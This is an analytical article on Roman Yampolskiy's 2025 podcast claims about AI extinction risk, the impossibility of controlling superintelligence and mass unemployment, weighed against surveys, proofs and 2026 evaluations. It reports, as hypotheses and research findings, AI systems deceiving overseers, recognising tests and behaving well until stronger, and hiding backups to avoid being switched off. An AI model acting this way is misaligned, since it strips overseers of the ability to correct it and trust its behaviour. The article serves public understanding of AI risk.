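# Roman Yampolskiy on The Diary of a CEO (2025): his claims about AI catastrophe, unemployment and control

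## What Yampolskiy said in the interview

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never be able to keep control of an AI system smarter than all of them. On 4 September 2025 the British podcaster Steven Bartlett released a 90-minute interview with him on The Diary of a CEO, titled *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030*. In it, Yampolskiy forecasts that AI could bring 99% unemployment within about five years. People also link the interview with his estimate that AI is almost certain to wipe out humanity, but he gave that estimate elsewhere.

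### Guest and host

Yampolskiy came to the subject through computer security. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), he said his doctorate, finished in 2008, was on security for online poker, where casinos had trouble with bots, programs that play in a person's place. He wrote algorithms to detect them, then realised that the bots would keep getting better. His undated faculty page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, lists him as a tenured associate professor and founder of the university's Cyber Security Lab. His books include *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and, with Soenke Ziesche, *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (2025). Bartlett's team credits him with over 100 papers on the dangers of AI. The faculty page, which is some years out of date, counts over 100 publications, but across all his fields, including digital forensics, games and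 biometrics.

He also told Bartlett that he coined the term "AI safety", and immediately clarified that he meant the term, not the field. The claim is partly supported, though mainly by Yampolskiy's own account. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) dates the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", with "AI Safety" as its shorthand, to 2010, and his first conference paper on it to 2011. (The co-author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) The paper acknowledges that someone may have used the phrase informally before him, and notes a 1995 journal article with "Safe AI" in its title.

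Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues may have used the phrase in the same year, when they mentioned research on "AI safety technologies" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). They wrote for the Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI catastrophe, but the copy now in circulation was typeset later under the institute's newer name, so the phrase may not date from 2010. A founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute argues in *Alignment and safety part one* that the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to win respectability by including humbler problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. Yampolskiy can fairly claim an early academic use of the phrase, perhaps the earliest, as the name of a research programme.

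Bartlett is an entrepreneur and investor known to British viewers from the BBC's *Dragons' Den*. His long, ad-supported podcast regularly covers AI, and he told Yampolskiy that every episode on the subject draws comments asking why nobody can just unplug it. He interviews as a technical layman. He brought a list of dates and asked Yampolskiy for a prediction for each. He also brought a paper Yampolskiy co-wrote on arguments against worrying about AI safety, and put several of those arguments to him as questions.

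### The terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Yampolskiy's example was protein folding, or predicting what shape a protein takes, which a narrow system already does better than any human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He called its boundary "very fuzzy" and thought one could argue that the systems of 2025 were already a weak version of it. He thought a scientist from 20 years earlier would have taken them for full AGI. This fuzzy boundary makes it hard to judge whether any forecast of AGI by a given year, including his own, has come true.

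He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system smarter than all humans in all domains. He said it did not yet exist, because brilliant people still clearly outperformed AI in science and engineering. His definition is stricter than the one in UofL News, which requires only that a superintelligence far exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) framed the control problem as the question of how humanity can stay safely in charge while getting the benefits of a superior intelligence. He allowed that some cases are easy, such as a tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can check line by line and control completely. But he focused on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. When he says that control is impossible, he means permanent control of that system, so his claim would hold even if the system behaved well for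 ten years and then stopped.

P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe. Speakers have different outcomes and time spans in mind, so two people's figures are often not comparable.

### The claims, in order

This section takes the episode's wording from automatic transcripts. Two of them, including Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, agree on the opening passages, but the software makes some errors. Sozai's transcript has "Litecoin", a cryptocurrency, where Yampolskiy apparently said "light cone", the part of the universe that a signal could ever reach.

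Yampolskiy began by saying that he wanted to make sure the superintelligence that companies are trying to build "does not kill everyone". He argued that developers have learned to make a system smarter by adding computing power and data, but have no comparable method for making it safe. Between six and seven minutes in, he said that he had worked on safe AI for at least five years believing it was achievable. But each part of the problem led to ten more, and those to a hundred, and he concluded that all of them were "not just difficult, they're impossible to solve".

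Yampolskiy uses "impossible" in a strict sense. In the 2020 paper he borrowed a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, who said the word can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had only ever used it in the second, weaker sense, while Yampolskiy said he was seeking a proof. In the interview, Bartlett's listeners heard his conclusion and some analogies but not the proofs, so his written work is needed to judge whether they fully support the conclusion.

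The show's chapter list places the start of Yampolskiy's dated predictions at 10:07. He said there would "probably" be AGI in 2027, and he attributed that date to prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and the heads of the leading AI companies. The company heads have a commercial reason to say that AGI is close. His own evidence, given a minute earlier, was the pace of progress in mathematics. He said that language models had struggled to multiply three-digit numbers three years before, but by 2025 were winning olympiad competitions and helping with proofs.

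At about 11 minutes, Yampolskiy argued that AGI would lead to 99% unemployment. Once it exists, he reasoned, an employer could get a worker's output from a free model or a $20 subscription. Computer work would be automated first. Physical work would follow with humanoid robots, which he said are "maybe 5 years behind". People would keep only the jobs where customers prefer a human for personal reasons.

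He qualified this almost immediately. "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice", he told Bartlett, and gave the example of video phones, which engineers had in the 1970s but hardly anyone used until the iPhone. He expected AI to be capable of replacing most people in most occupations soon, but people might keep their jobs for a good deal longer. His 99% is a claim about capability (what AI could do), but many listeners will have heard it as a claim about deployment (what employers actually use it for), and his own phrasing ("we're looking at a world where...") did not make the difference clear.

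Yampolskiy predicted that in 2030 robots would have enough dexterity to compete with people in every domain, including plumbing (22:17). This struck Bartlett, who had thought of plumbing as the last safe trade. Yampolskiy said that intelligence is what matters and that robot bodies would be no great turning point, because an AI without a body can already hire people over the internet and pay them in Bitcoin.

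Yampolskiy again borrowed his prediction for 2045 (24:11), this time from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the "singularity" that year. The singularity is the point at which AI does research so fast that people can no longer follow it. Yampolskiy asked Bartlett to imagine a new iPhone coming out every month instead of every year, then every day, then every second. When Bartlett brought up 2100 (46:37), Yampolskiy said there might be no humans left, or the world might be one that people today could not understand.

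Bartlett also asked, at 37:34, for the most likely path to human extinction. Yampolskiy answered that he could only discuss paths he could foresee, and chose an engineered virus. In his scenario, someone uses a very advanced biological tool to design a new pathogen before superintelligence arrives, and it "gets everyone or most everyone". He named terrorists, psychopaths and doomsday cults as people who might do this, since they have tried to kill as many people as they could but lacked the means. He warned against reading much into the example. If Bartlett's French bulldog could be asked how its owner might kill it, he said, it would talk about biting. He thought people asked about superintelligence are similarly limited, and name viruses because viruses are familiar to them.

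This virus differs from the danger discussed in the rest of the interview because a person chooses to release it and the AI involved follows instructions.

### The probability question

Bartlett asked for a probability of catastrophe once, at 4:48. Yampolskiy gave no number, replying that "nobody can tell you for sure what's going to happen". He added that people who are not in control will not get the outcomes they want, and that the outcomes people would like are a tiny part of an almost infinite space of possibilities. Bartlett did not press him and asked instead who Yampolskiy was and how long he had been doing this work.

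Yampolskiy's answer is clearly pessimistic, but it can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how well developers can steer towards the tiny part, which is in dispute. He comes closest to an estimate in the trailer, the edited extracts that play before the interview, where he says that after a switch to superintelligence "we will most likely regret it terribly". His famous figure comes from a different podcast in 2024, when he told Lex Fridman that he put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 99.9%.

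Two statements in the interview are easy to mistake for Yampolskiy's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The 99% figure refers to the share of people without work. His answer "very close to certainty", at about 1:02:00, was to Bartlett's question about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world people experience is a program running on somebody else's computer. The Diary Of A CEO's chapter list titles that part of the interview "How Certain Are You We're in a Simulation?"

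### What he wants done

Yampolskiy advised developers to build narrow AI instead of superintelligence. He said a company that cures breast cancer with a specialised tool makes billions of dollars and everyone benefits. He did not expect moral appeals to persuade companies, because he thinks their only legal obligation is to make money for their investors. He hoped self-interest would persuade the people running these projects, many of whom are young and rich, because money would stop mattering to them if they understood that superintelligence would kill them too. He answered Bartlett's worry about China in the same way. Whoever has the better AI today has the better military, he argued, but nobody controls a superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it. He thought a rival government that understood this would also hold back.

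For everyone else he supported peaceful protest, which Bartlett raised at 54:08. He had been more specific the year before, when he told UofL News that people could vote for politicians who understand the subject, stop paying for AI subscriptions and demand regulation, red tape included, since it moves money from computing to lawyers. (Asked next about students, he said they had no choice but to use the tools or become obsolete.)

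Building only narrow tools would still leave open the path to extinction that Yampolskiy finds easiest to picture, because it doesn't require superintelligence. It requires only a very good biological tool and a person who wants to misuse it.

He also did not present abstention as a permanent answer. The cost of training falls every year, and he expected that eventually "a guy in a laptop" could build a superintelligence. Some people propose monitoring the whole planet to prevent this, but he did not think that was feasible. He wanted to delay superintelligence, so that it would take 50 years instead of five. Bartlett found this not very hopeful, and Yampolskiy replied that it "depends on how old you are".

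Yampolskiy told Bartlett that people are still in control today and can decide not to build superintelligence: "It's not over until it's over." When Bartlett asked whether he slept well, he said "really well", and explained that people are built not to dwell on bad outcomes they cannot change. But six weeks later, *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), an article in his university's UofL News, said that the safety of AI systems kept him up at night. It also repeated his call for a pause on superintelligence until someone establishes controls, "if that ever occurs".

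## Why he says superintelligence cannot be controlled, and whether doom follows

Yampolskiy did not give Bartlett a probability of catastrophe, but journalists and podcasters had been attributing estimates close to 100% to him since early 2024. These estimates differ, and most come without the details needed to interpret them.

### Where the figures come from

In spring 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that Yampolskiy put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999%. Elon Musk had just told a conference that the chance was about 10% or 20%, and Yampolskiy told Business Insider that Musk was "a bit too conservative". TechRadar gave no time span and didn't make clear whether the figure assumes somebody builds superintelligence.

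The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, does not support the usual account, also given above, that he told Fridman the chance of extinction within a hundred years was 99.9%. In his introduction, Fridman himself put Yampolskiy's probability of AGI killing all humans at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman then asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation in the next hundred years, Yampolskiy gave no number. He compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is.

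Windows Central nevertheless reported 99.9% in connection with that appearance. The headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, gives the same figure, again for the chance that AI wipes out humanity and again with no condition or time span in the accompanying text. Three months later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave his estimate as 99.99%.

At 99.9%, humanity has one chance in 1,000 of surviving. At 99.999999%, the chance is one in 100 million, which is 100,000 times smaller. None of these reports includes a calculation that could explain the difference, so the extra nines are probably just emphasis.

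Yampolskiy told Fridman that if people create general superintelligences, he does not expect "a good outcome long-term for humanity". This prediction is conditional and has no date. Besides extinction, it covers futures in which people suffer so badly that they wish they were dead, futures in which machines do everything better and people lose their sense of purpose, and futures in which people are safe but live "like animals in a zoo".

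### The argument

Yampolskiy first argues that people cannot foresee everything a smarter agent would do, because if they could, they would be as smart as it is. He told Fridman that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans have.

He adds that developers don't understand even the systems they have now. He compares training a model to watering a plant. A developer supplies data and computing power, the model grows, and people then spend years finding out what it can do. He expects better tools to help only partly, because the only complete explanation of a model with trillions of connections is the model itself, which nobody can take in. Any shorter explanation leaves things out, and a deceptive system could choose which things.

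Developers therefore rely on guardrails, and Yampolskiy thinks a guardrail is only a fence, which an intruder can tunnel under or walk around. He doubted that there was a single language model that nobody had got to misbehave. Testing has a similar weakness, because a system may realise that it is in a test and behave well until it is stronger. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".)

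Yampolskiy said AI capability is growing faster than safety. Ten times the computing power produces a better model, he said, but giving a research group ten times the money does not produce ten times the safety. He added that he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name ten in safety.

He also told Bartlett that the outcomes people would like are a tiny part of all the possible ones, so a system nobody can steer will almost certainly end up somewhere else. He doesn't think people could switch it off either. He compared it with the Bitcoin network, which runs on so many machines that it has no off switch, and he told Fridman that a superintelligence might wait for a decade while it gathered resources and made backups. According to the editor's notes in The Singju Post (2026), he argued on the podcast Triggernometry in April 2026 that current models already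 show deception and self-preservation, and that humanity has already lost the battle for control. He had told Bartlett earlier, however, that people were still in charge.

Yampolskiy's claim is about permanent control, so he can accept that developers may do a good job with the next few models. He worries that people would have no chance to recover from the worst failure. He said humanity cannot be replaced the way a bank replaces a credit card after a hack.

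### What the proofs cover

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good. He concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety, because people in charge can give foolish or malicious orders, and putting the AI in charge means people lose control.

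The mathematical support comes from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single method gets this right for every program. If somebody had a perfect checker, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

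Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Doing harm can be treated as one of these properties. Somebody could take any harmless program X and write a new program that runs X and, if X stops, does something harmful. A perfect harm-checker could then reveal whether X stops by checking the new program, and Turing's proof rules that out.

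The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses Rice's theorem to argue that people cannot reliably recognise a superintelligence's harmful intent ahead of time, and cannot fully verify software or the behaviour of intelligent agents.

But the theorem is about a method that has to work on all programs. It leaves open whether somebody can verify a particular one. Developers can build a system in a restricted form that is easier to check, and refuse to run anything the checker can't clear. Yampolskiy accepts that this works for small programs with fixed code. He replies that a superintelligence would keep rewriting its code and could store parts of it elsewhere. He adds that nobody knows how to prove things about the physical world or people's states of mind, and that the checking software would itself need checking. These are good reasons to expect verification to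 be extremely hard, but they are mostly engineering reasons and lack the certainty of a theorem.

The survey is also much more cautious about Yampolskiy's proof that AI is uncontrollable than he is on podcasts. It lists the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions", because the proof depends on a paradox. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper illustrated this with the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without breaking it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof covers only explicit control, and that it applies equally to controlling a human being, or even oneself. Employers still manage their staff reasonably well. The survey calls for more research on the other three kinds of control, and does not list as proven in general the claim that people couldn't switch an AI off. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are unobtainable but that "probabilistic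 guarantees are attainable", and ask how much would be enough.

### From no guarantee to disaster

Being unable to prove that something is safe doesn't make disaster likely. Nobody can prove that the next passenger flight will land safely, but it almost certainly will. Yampolskiy answers that the stakes are different. With all of humanity at risk, he told Fridman, safety has to be "a hundred percent indefinitely", and the company should have to prove that its product is safe, as a drug manufacturer does. I think this is a strong argument against building superintelligence, since even a 5% chance of extinction could be ample reason to stop. But it doesn't show that extinction is likely, which is the conclusion in the headlines.

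He also argued that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually make a mistake, however well its makers verify it. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so some errors are practically certain. Extinction, however, requires an error that kills everyone before anybody can correct it, and the number of decisions doesn't show how common such errors are.

The point about the tiny share of acceptable outcomes has a similar gap. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but people write readable books because they don't pick letters at random. Developers don't pick AI systems at random either, since training pushes a model towards behaviour they want. Yampolskiy's best reply is that developers can only reward the behaviour they see, and a system that passes every test may change later, as a person from a religious family may read new books and lose their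 faith. The disagreement is then about how well training works and whether its effects last, which can't be settled by the share of possible outcomes that are acceptable.

Unpredictability matters less than it seems to. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. A superintelligence with bad goals would beat people just as predictably. Brcic and Yampolskiy define unpredictability as being unable to foresee an AI's specific actions even when its final goals are known, so a superintelligence with good goals could surprise people constantly and still help them. Yampolskiy doubts that anybody could know the goals or keep them fixed, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

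Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, objects that arguments for AI catastrophe tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. An AI may have some reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off, but it takes over only if that reason outweighs the forces against it, such as its training, human monitoring and competing AI systems. Yampolskiy argued in the way she criticizes when Fridman suggested that superintelligence might turn out to be only a few times smarter than people. He agreed that it might, but said that "to dominate long-term, you just need some advantage". People have long had a large advantage over rats without wiping them out, although rats don't control anything.

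Someone can think catastrophe is likely without thinking control is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, yet Yampolskiy's 2022 paper quotes him as saying he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing. On that view, the danger is that people will run out of time, so the current state of safety work matters more than the theorems.

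### Whether safety is keeping up

Some of the best recent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the AI company's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made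 no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges several of the problems Yampolskiy describes. It warns that models might have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

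This evidence supports Yampolskiy's claim that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety. If the risk is low mainly because models are limited, it will rise as they improve, unless safety methods improve too. But the evidence doesn't show that safety methods can't improve, and it covers only one company's models at one time.

### The arithmetic of near-certainty

Suppose extinction requires three steps: somebody builds a superintelligence, people permanently lose control of it, and the loss of control kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then the product of the three steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each step is 99% likely, the result is 0.99³, or about 97%. To reach 99.9%, each step has to be about 99.97% likely. If we assume that somebody builds the system, the other two steps each have to be about 99.95%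 likely to reach 99.9%.

The step from losing control to extinction has the least support, partly because of Yampolskiy's own writing. His 2022 paper states that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. If there is a one in ten chance that people lose control but survive in something like his zoo, the chance of extinction can't be above 90%.

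Near-certainty also leaves almost no room for a mistake in the argument. "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before," Yampolskiy told Fridman, and he suggested that a disaster might halt the development of advanced chips or somebody might find a safer way to build AI. Suppose his argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case extinction would be 10% likely. Even if extinction is certain when the argument is right, its overall probability is 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.10), or 99.1%.

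The time span makes an even bigger difference, because a modest yearly risk can produce almost any overall figure, depending on how many years are counted. With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over 100 years and 99.3% over 500, and it takes nearly 690 years to reach 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% within the hundred years Fridman asked about would require a yearly risk of about 6.7%.

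But the yearly risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never rises above about 18%. Yampolskiy may be right that the risk will never reach zero, but catastrophe could still be unlikely if people keep reducing the yearly risk fast enough.

### What other researchers estimate

In a 2023 survey by Grace's group, AI Impacts, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave much larger figures. The survey is three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since.

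Individual estimates vary far more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, put the risk below 0.01%, according to TechRadar. Musk told a US senator in March 2025 that annihilation was "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years, according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put it at 10% to 20%, but Axios also quotes him saying that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yampolskiy's figures are extreme even compared with Yudkowsky's.

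These estimates became a public controversy in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

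Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year. If that rate continued, the total risk would be about 65% over one century and more than 99% over five centuries. Hubinger made no such projection, and the rate could easily rise or fall. Still, he and Yampolskiy may disagree less about the danger in the next few years than their percentages suggest.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, came closer to Yampolskiy's position. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and said most people could die as a result. Unlike Yampolskiy, he left open the possibility that researchers could make alignment robust enough first.

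## The forecast of 99% unemployment

Yampolskiy's forecast about jobs requires only AGI and employers who would rather pay for software than for staff, not superintelligence or a loss of control over AI. It is easier to check than his views on extinction because he gave dates and governments publish employment figures every month.

### The argument

Yampolskiy expected that AGI, costing $20 a month or less, would replace people who work at computers from 2027, and that humanoid robots would replace manual workers about five years later.

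For two centuries people have worried about machines taking jobs, but so far most displaced workers, or their children, have found other work. Tractors replaced many farm workers, for example, but could not do office work. Yampolskiy told Bartlett that this option is disappearing, because an AI that can do most intellectual work can also do whatever new jobs appear, which would leave no safe occupation to retrain for. In his example, people were first told to learn to code and then to learn to write prompts for AI, but he thought AI was already overtaking them at that too.

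That leaves the jobs where a customer wants a human being for personal reasons, such as a rich person who keeps a human accountant out of habit. Yampolskiy expected very few of these, and his 99% forecast depends on that. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November, a rate of 4.0%, which implies that about 165 million have jobs. One per cent of that is under 1.7 million, roughly half the number of public-school teachers in the country. If parents, patients and voters also insisted on human nurses, nursery staff, judges and police officers, a tenth of today's jobs could easily remain. Losing 90% of jobs would be almost as shocking as losing 99%, but Yampolskiy offered no calculation for 99%, and he probably just meant "nearly all", as with the extra nines in his extinction estimates.

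Economists have a standard objection to the claim about price, which they call comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. In the same way, if computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, even if AI could do that work better. Yampolskiy's argument therefore needs AI labour to be so cheap and plentiful that nobody has to ration it. (Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee decent pay either. People might keep their jobs only by working for less than they can live on.)

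In 2026 some large customers were still rationing their use of AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that Uber's technology chief used up the year's IT budget on AI, and that its chief operating officer then called the costs "harder to justify". Microsoft was giving up some of its licences for Claude Code, a programming agent. Prices may well fall, but these companies were not getting a worker's labour for $20 a month.

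### What he left open

Yampolskiy's own example of slow adoption is the video phone, which took roughly 35 years to catch on. If employers took as long to adopt AGI, mass unemployment would arrive in the 2060s. The delay would probably be shorter, because a video phone is useless until other people have one, whereas an employer can replace a worker without waiting for anyone else.

Yampolskiy's "five years" could end in 2030, counting from the interview, or in 2032, counting from AGI in 2027. Near the end of the conversation, he said existing models could already replace 60% of jobs but had not done so. He also agreed that unemployment would rise gradually over 20 years, which moves the forecast from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s.

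The starting date is uncertain too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey team asked about every *occupation* becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years suggests that the researchers had no settled view. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, and 2027 now looks less far-fetched, but Yampolskiy's "probably" was much more confident than the researchers' 10% estimate.

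### Losing 9% of jobs every month

For employment to fall at a constant rate to 1% of its present level by December 2030, 48 months from now, employers would have to cut about 9% of the remaining jobs every month (1 − 0.01^(1/48)). In the United States, that would mean losing about 15 million jobs in the first month and more than two thirds of all jobs in the first year. US payrolls fell by about 14% in April 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy, but that happened only once and hiring soon resumed.

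A slow start makes the later fall steeper. If employment holds steady until the end of 2028, it must then drop by more than 17% a month. With a deadline of December 2032, the monthly drop is about 6%. Spread over 20 years, it is 1.9%, which removes a fifth of the remaining jobs every year.

The official unemployment rate would understate a collapse like this. Statisticians divide the number of unemployed people by the labour force, which consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. Somebody who gives up looking is no longer counted in either number. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 work, 2 are looking for work and 38 are doing neither. If half of the workers lose their jobs and all of them look for new ones, the rate is 32 out of 62, or 52%. If 20 of the 30 who lost their jobs stop looking, the rate falls to 12 out of 42, or 29%, although just as many people are out of work.

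Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the country lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but the unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The share of the population in work is therefore a better measure for testing Yampolskiy's forecast. It was 59.3% that month, and losing 99% of jobs would reduce it to about 0.6%.

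### What AI can do

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a direct test of AI on work done at a computer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, a month after Yampolskiy said that existing models could replace 60% of jobs. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. This figure isn't directly comparable to Yampolskiy's, because a job involves more than a single project, but an agent with such a low success rate can't replace many freelancers, so his claim about existing models was almost certainly wrong.

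He was much better at predicting the direction of change. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In 13 months the best systems went from failing nearly every project to matching a professional on about two in five. Freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because they come with a written brief and a clear end, and don't require working with colleagues or remembering what the client wanted last year.

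METR measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put this at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held until the end of 2027, it would reach around 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. An AI that could be left alone with two months' work would satisfy many people's idea of AGI, and would arrive when Yampolskiy predicts. But these are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. An employer also needs a success rate far above 50%, unless the work is easy to check.

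Physical work is further behind, with driving the main exception. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But California barred the cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Regulators can restrict a machine that is safer than people on average because it makes rare mistakes that a person wouldn't.

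Humanoid robots have had simpler jobs than plumbing. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, lifting sheet-metal parts into place for welding. That job repeats one movement in one spot, while a plumber first has to find the leak, perhaps in pipes that someone else installed 50 years ago. Yampolskiy forecasts that robots will be able to compete with plumbers by 2030.

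### What has happened to jobs

The latest US unemployment rate, 4.0%, is slightly lower than when the interview came out. Economists disagree about whether this is good news. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who thinks the economy can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the same jobs report "shockingly weak" and said employers were neither hiring nor firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas sees a new normal in which productivity grows but employment barely does. That is roughly what the early stages of AI replacing workers would look like, but a labour force that lost a million people in a year would also hold down job growth. Investment in AI is also creating some jobs for now, and helped manufacturers add 13,000 in November.

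British unemployment fell to 4.6% in the three months to September but remained high among the young, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) notes the Office for National Statistics' warning that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) reports that 75.4% of working-age people had jobs, up from 75.1% a year earlier. But vacancies kept falling, and about a million young people were not in work, education or training. Hospitality and retail, where many of them would have started work, lost 140,000 jobs in a year. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for that loss, since language models don't wait tables or stack shelves.

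National totals could hide an effect on the people most at risk, so researchers have focused on young workers in occupations that AI is good at. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable. A relative fall also grows when other occupations expand, so the figure doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. The losses were concentrated where AI does a task outright rather than helping a person do it, and the pattern held when the researchers excluded technology firms. The 16% figure comes from the November 2025 version of the paper, which the team revised in August 2026.

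Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the main challenge to this reading. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, which partly addresses the problem, but this does not account for a firm that responds to higher interest rates by cutting its junior programmers and keeping its receptionists.

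Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster than before. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring. But Axios had reported in May, citing Stanford researchers, that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the least exposed sectors. Some of the disagreement may arise because sectors and occupations group workers differently (a hospital employs programmers, for example).

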